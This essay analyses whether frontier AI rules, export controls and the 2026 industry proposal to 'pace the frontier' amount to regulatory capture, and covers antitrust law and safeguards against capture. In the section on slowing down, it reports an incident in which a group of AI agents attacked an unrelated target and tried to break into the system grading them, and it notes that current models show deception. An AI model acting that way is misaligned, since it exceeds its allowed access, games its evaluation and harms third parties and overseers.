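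A training licence goes further, because a developer needs approval before training starts. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested to a Senate subcommittee in 2023 that a new agency license the most capable models. Congress did not create the agency. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, revived part of the idea by proposing that the government be able to block risky training.

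Export controls already require permission for some access to compute. Chinese developers had avoided some of these controls by renting Nvidia chips in other countries. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

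| Limit | Status in early December 2026 | Main target | Permission needed first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | Models above 10²⁵ operations | No |
| California's SB 53 | In force | Models above 10²⁶ operations | No |
| New York and Illinois laws | From January 2027 | Large frontier developers | No |
| Cloud customer checks | Proposed in 2024 | Foreign customers of American clouds | No |
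| Training licences | Proposed | The most capable models | Yes |
| American export rules | In force | Chinese use of advanced chips | Yes |

### How would capture happen?

George Stigler's 1971 article *The Theory of Economic Regulation* explains why a rule meant to protect the public may end up serving an industry. Suppose a rule raises the profits of four companies by $100 million each and costs 200 million customers $3 apiece. The public loses $600 million and the companies gain only $400 million. But each company has good reason to hire lobbyists, while no customer will spend much time or money to save $3.

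Stigler thought that industries with enough political power would try to use it to keep out new competitors. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines, had not let any new major carrier start since its creation in 1938.

Critics of compute limits similarly argue that compliance costs are harder for small companies to bear, that regulators depend on the leading companies for expertise, and that any limit on entry protects companies already in the market.

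Daniel Carpenter and David Moss set a stricter test in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), because people often allege capture when they just dislike a rule. Anyone alleging capture must explain what the public interest requires, show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest, and show that the industry intended this shift and acted to cause it. Carpenter and Moss also describe "corrosive capture", in which companies get rules weakened or left unenforced. Stigler's airlines, by contrast, wanted a strong regulator that would exclude rivals.

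Experts on AI policy seem to worry more about weak rules. Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 of them for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). Their main concerns were that companies would prevent regulation, weaken it or make it emphasise some goals over others. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, or influencing what policymakers discuss, and nine mentioned companies' control of information. The interviews show what well-informed people suspect but don't measure how often such influence occurs.

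### Do the costs fall on small companies?

Europe's data protection law, the GDPR, offers some evidence that limits on access to compute can give the largest companies control of the rules. In *Privacy and Market Concentration*, Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg (2023) tracked the outside technology suppliers that more than 27,000 websites used. In the week after enforcement began in 2018, the sites cut their use of them by 15% for European visitors. They were more likely to drop small suppliers, so concentration among suppliers rose by 17%. Most of the overall effect disappeared by the end of the year, but it lasted in advertising.

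The GDPR applies to companies of almost every size, while the Californian law reserves its most expensive duties for the largest. If compliance costs $5 million a year, that is 10% of revenue for a company with $50 million, 1% for one with $500 million and about 0.01% for one with $40 billion. The Californian law's revenue threshold exempts the smallest of these companies from the most expensive duties. The medium-sized company would still pay a much larger share of its revenue than the largest, so the law could slow a medium-sized challenger, though probably not by much.

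Amodei has also argued for sparing smaller companies that don't work at the frontier, according to an article in Lawfare. The article also warns that the definitions in many state and federal bills may not fit future models. A fixed compute threshold has this problem. If chips keep becoming 30% more cost-effective each year, the $280 million training run will cost about $75 million in five years, and a law aimed at the largest companies will cover much smaller developers. A revenue threshold avoids this but also exempts a well-funded start-up that trains a dangerous model before it has many customers.

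### Who supplies the expertise?

*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* examines six Senate hearings on AI in 2023 and 2024, at which 21 people, most of them representing the technology industry, gave 15 hours of testimony. The paper argues that participants used their account of the technology to dismiss other ways of governing it as infeasible or even anti-American.

That is good evidence of the agenda-setting that the experts in Wei and colleagues' study described. It is weaker evidence that companies used the hearings to get a rule against their rivals, since Congress didn't pass the licensing system that Altman and some senators had discussed.

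The pace of AI development makes the problem worse. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, from *The Lord of the Rings*, who takes a full day to greet another tree. A regulator that slow has to ask the companies what their newest systems can do. State telephone regulators similarly relied on AT&T in the 1970s for data about whether its competitors' equipment harmed the network.

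Regulators can depend less on AI developers by hiring their own experts, as Britain has done at its AI Security Institute. But the institute still needs developers' cooperation to examine unreleased models.

### Do the limits keep rivals out?

The disclosure laws do very little to keep rivals out. A newcomer that crosses the threshold in California has to publish documents, but no official can refuse it permission to train. A licensing agency could keep newcomers out, as the Civil Aeronautics Board did, particularly if it judged applicants by the safety record of models they had already released, since a newcomer would have no such record.

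Export rules clearly can reduce competition. The Business Times (2026), in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, cites unnamed sources who say that Moonshot, the developer of Kimi K3.1 Pro, expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses overseas access to Nvidia chips. If each new Kimi model started 64 days behind the best closed models, as K3.1 Pro did, and no other open model overtook it, the lag would grow daily until the next release. On average it would be

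releases every six months: 64 + 91 = 155 days

releases every year: 64 + 182 = 246 days

Other Chinese developers might fill the gap, but they would face the same rule. American developers would therefore gain, because they would face less competition, including from models that their customers can download for free.

A commercial benefit doesn't prove capture, because the rule has a national security purpose that many officials support independently. The leading companies also disagree about it. Amodei supports export controls, while Nvidia has lobbied against several of them because it wants to sell more chips. An earlier Biden administration rule, issued in January 2025, would have let the largest American cloud companies ship chips to much of the world more easily than smaller ones could. Oracle, itself a hyperscaler, opposed that rule along with Nvidia, and the Trump administration withdrew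 it.

### Which way do the companies lobby?

Many leading AI developers have fought regulation, though they should want more of it if it mainly protected them. In 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill to regulate AI more strictly, and the governor vetoed it. The AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* recounts that Anthropic first objected to the bill and later wrote that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs".

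In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued against it in *The New York Times*. *This AI Company Wants Washington To Keep Its Competitors Off the Market*, an article in the libertarian magazine Reason, replied that people should be sceptical whenever the head of an established company asks for regulation, and predicted that Anthropic would face less competition if it got its way. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. So far the prediction looks wrong for California, whose law mainly burdens companies of Anthropic's size.

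Federal policy has also changed in ways the industry didn't choose. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) reports that the industry had counted on President Trump's hands-off approach and was surprised by a plan to vet AI models. Some in the industry missed Biden-era regulation.

The companies' opposition weakens the claim that they control the rules to exclude rivals. It fits corrosive capture better, at least where they stopped or weakened a law. But Carpenter and Moss's test would still require a critic to show that the original proposal served the public interest and that lobbying stopped or weakened it.

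### The safety case for slowing down together

The clearest recent test is the 2026 dispute over "pacing the frontier". AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as moderating when AI systems above a given level of capability are developed, in one country or worldwide. In July, employees of several leading developers had asked for government support for an international effort to make this possible.

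*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published on 12 September, gives the fullest version of the argument. Amodei wrote that progress had become drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. If this continued unchecked, it could outrun people's ability to understand and control the systems. Amodei was also worried by an incident in July, when a large group of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a target unrelated to their task, and tried to break into the system that graded them. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group with similar motives could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

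Amodei also answers an old objection to slowing down, that nobody would know what to do with the extra time. He accepts that this was true in 2023, when models could not act coherently in the world, and compares safety research on those models to studying human psychology with bacteria. Current models show deception and other dangerous behaviour, so researchers can learn from them. He therefore thinks an extra year or two before models become critically powerful could greatly reduce the risk.

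Competition is the reason for doing this together. Suppose two developers earn the following profits, with company A's listed first:

| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows down | 6, 6 | 1, 7 |
| A races | 7, 1 | 4, 4 |

Companies A and B each earn more by racing, whatever the other does. So both race and earn 4, although each would earn 6 if both slowed down. If racing also endangers the public, everyone has a reason to want an agreement that neither company can reach alone.

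Amodei proposed three steps. First, each developer would give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, so that others could verify what it was doing. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law required it. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately.

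Some safety researchers think this is too little. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China. This would require international agreement, and Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research first to show that it is serious. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) favours controlling the speed of development over stopping it, but complains that nobody has explained how pacing would work or who would enforce it.

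### Why might it be illegal?

The profit table also fits an ordinary cartel. Two companies that agree to release new products more slowly can save on research while customers keep paying for the old ones. Their profits look the same whether they slow down for safety or for money, so regulators have to judge the effect on everyone else.

The concentration of compute makes it more important to judge the real purpose of an agreement between AI companies. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI together used about 5.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, roughly a third to two-fifths of the AI compute then running. An agreement between them would be easier to verify because there are so few companies to watch, but it would also do more harm if its real purpose was profit.

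American courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as price-fixing, as illegal whatever their purpose. They judge others under the "rule of reason", which weighs harm to competition against benefits to it, so a safety benefit may not count. In 1978 an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the ban, holding that only Congress could decide that competition itself was harmful. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) points out that uncertainty about whether safety benefits count can deter useful work such as joint safety testing. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) warns that antitrust law might prevent a coordinated pause even if outsiders verified it.

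The companies asked both Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Some senators had already tried to add an AI antitrust exemption to the annual defence bill, Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*. Congress granted a similar exemption for telephone mergers in 1921, which helped AT&T absorb its competitors.

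### The case against an exemption

*David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) approvingly recounts how Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, asked why AI companies needed the government's permission to slow down. A company can slow down by itself, and Anthropic has done so to a small extent. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic has delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks and adopted a 14-day wait before using a new frontier model to improve the next one. But the wait Amodei proposes for every company by law is 60 to 90 days. The difference suggests how much further Anthropic would go if its competitors had to do the same, and Sacks's question leaves out this competitive pressure.

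Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the companies' sincerity because they wanted safety regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time (Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). The two requests can be consistent, since a company might want a private agreement while it waits for a law. But under a law, Congress or a regulator sets the pace and is accountable for it, while an exemption could let the companies set it themselves.

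In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) is mainly concerned with who sets the pace. Karpf agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but does not want the industry to police itself, and notes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed to slow it. Daniel Hanley and Arnav Rao of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopoly, go further in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026). They call the request for an exemption "a ruse" and offer a way to structure safety talks until the government takes the lead.

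There is some historical support for these critics' view. In 1969 the Justice Department accused American carmakers of using an agreement to share pollution-control technology to delay that technology. The government argued that the agreement, which had looked like cooperation for the public's benefit, removed each company's incentive to develop better equipment first. The companies settled without admitting wrongdoing.

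The proposed slowdown was challenged in court within a week of Amodei's September essay. Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had publicly agreed with the essay on the day it appeared. On 18 September, four subscribers to AI services sued the companies in California, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI* (Huamani, 2026). They argue that an agreement to make slower progress than competition would produce reduces the value of their subscriptions. The complaint relies on the companies' public statements. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that Amodei had written that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver, and that Altman had said OpenAI would not wait for one.

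The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down on its own. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) notes that they also don't object to companies asking for regulation. The Supreme Court protected such requests in 1961, in a case about railways that had campaigned for laws to hold back the trucking industry.

Proving an agreement may be difficult. In 2007 the Supreme Court dismissed a case in which customers accused the regional telephone companies of agreeing to stay out of one another's territories. The court held that similar behaviour did not by itself suggest a conspiracy. Public support for an essay is more explicit than similar behaviour, but it may still not be a commitment to slow down. Plaintiffs would also need to show that the commitment harmed them.

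Most antitrust experts consulted for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a collection of their individual views, reject an exemption but would welcome guidance from the antitrust agencies. That guidance could be a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it intends to challenge a particular plan. One expert who favoured guidance worried that relying on existing principles alone would invite agencies and courts to trade off competition against safety, a judgement beyond the agencies' remit and expertise. Another thought any explicit coordination needed an exemption or guidance.

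Guidance from antitrust agencies would suit joint testing or sharing information about dangerous behaviour. An article in Lawfare proposes that the agencies promise to judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason instead of treating it as automatically illegal. A limit on how fast companies improve their products is harder to fit into existing law, so legislation would suit it better.

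### Does the dispute pass the test for capture?

The companies intended to change policy and acted to do so, which meets part of Carpenter and Moss's test. But the government resisted the exemption, so policy had not moved the way the companies asked. It is also uncertain whether a slowdown would harm the public, because that depends on how dangerous the next models are.

Amodei's November plan for legislation moved away from private coordination. Its five principles are risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing the frontier. A company that obeys a waiting period set by law isn't making an agreement with its competitors. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes passages in which Amodei also supports letting states pass stricter laws in most areas and opposes weakening companies' liability for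 harm. An established company trying to protect itself would be more likely to ask for one lenient national law and a shield from lawsuits.

Even so, the effect on competition depends on which companies have to wait. The leading open-weight model was 93 days behind the best public closed models in early December. If a wait of 60 to 90 days slowed only the leaders, followers could close much of that gap. If every company had to wait when it reached a given capability, the leaders would keep more of their advantage. *AI leaders beg* (Axios, 2026) reported that Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", and *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) described a chilly reception outside Anthropic.

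The policy the companies did get was mostly voluntary. In late September they met President Trump at the White House about an accord on "super intelligence" that included internal and external audits and oversight by company boards. The White House was considering whether to give it legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up part of the message as "police yourselves". The accord is closer to the weak regulation that Wei and colleagues' experts feared than to a barrier against newcomers. But the administration already favoured light regulation, so the accord doesn't show that the companies changed its position.

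### Which safeguards have evidence behind them?

**Duties scaled to size** protect small companies most directly, but thresholds can change behaviour. In *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (2016), Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen found that French companies clustered just below 50 employees, the size at which stricter labour rules began. An AI developer is unlikely to turn down revenue to avoid publishing a safety framework, but it might keep a training run just under a compute threshold or add capability afterwards through fine-tuning. California counts later fine-tuning towards its threshold for that reason.

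**Independent expertise** depends on who pays the experts and where they work. Amodei cites bank supervisors who work inside banks as a precedent for embedded evaluators. But when the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked the finance professor David Beim to review its supervision after the 2008 financial crisis, he found that its staff had often deferred to the banks. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Esther Duflo and colleagues, provides stronger evidence from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. When the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and checked some of their work, the auditors reported more truthfully and the factories polluted less. An AI law could apply all three measures to evaluators.

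Governments also need experts of their own. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) proposes avoiding heavy regulation for now while building the capacity to regulate well later. Building that capacity would reduce governments' dependence on the companies, but the companies may become harder to regulate if governments wait too long.

**Public records of contacts** make capture easier to detect. The public learned how AT&T had influenced its 1956 antitrust settlement only when a congressional committee investigated. The Tunney Act of 1974 requires companies to disclose most of their contacts with the government about such settlements. When Judge Greene reviewed AT&T's 1982 settlement under that law, he demanded changes, including giving the local telephone companies the Yellow Pages business. There is less evidence that disclosure prevents influence, and officials can still follow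 an industry's advice openly.

**Expiry dates** force lawmakers to reconsider a rule, which is useful for compute thresholds that go out of date. From the 1970s, many American states adopted laws that closed agencies unless legislators renewed them. Several states later dropped these laws because the reviews took a lot of work and most agencies survived. Expiry may work better for a narrow exemption. A 2006 American law let companies cooperate on treatments for biological attacks and epidemics, but officials had to approve each agreement and the exemption was temporary. The law is a useful model for talks between companies about AI safety, although it provides little evidence about how well such exemptions work.

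**Guaranteed research access** needs enforcement as well as a legal right. The EU's Digital Services Act of 2022 gave researchers a right to data from the largest online platforms. The first penalty came about three years later, in December 2025, when the Commission fined the social network X €120 million, partly for obstructing that access. The American state laws on frontier AI give outside researchers no similar right to examine closed models.
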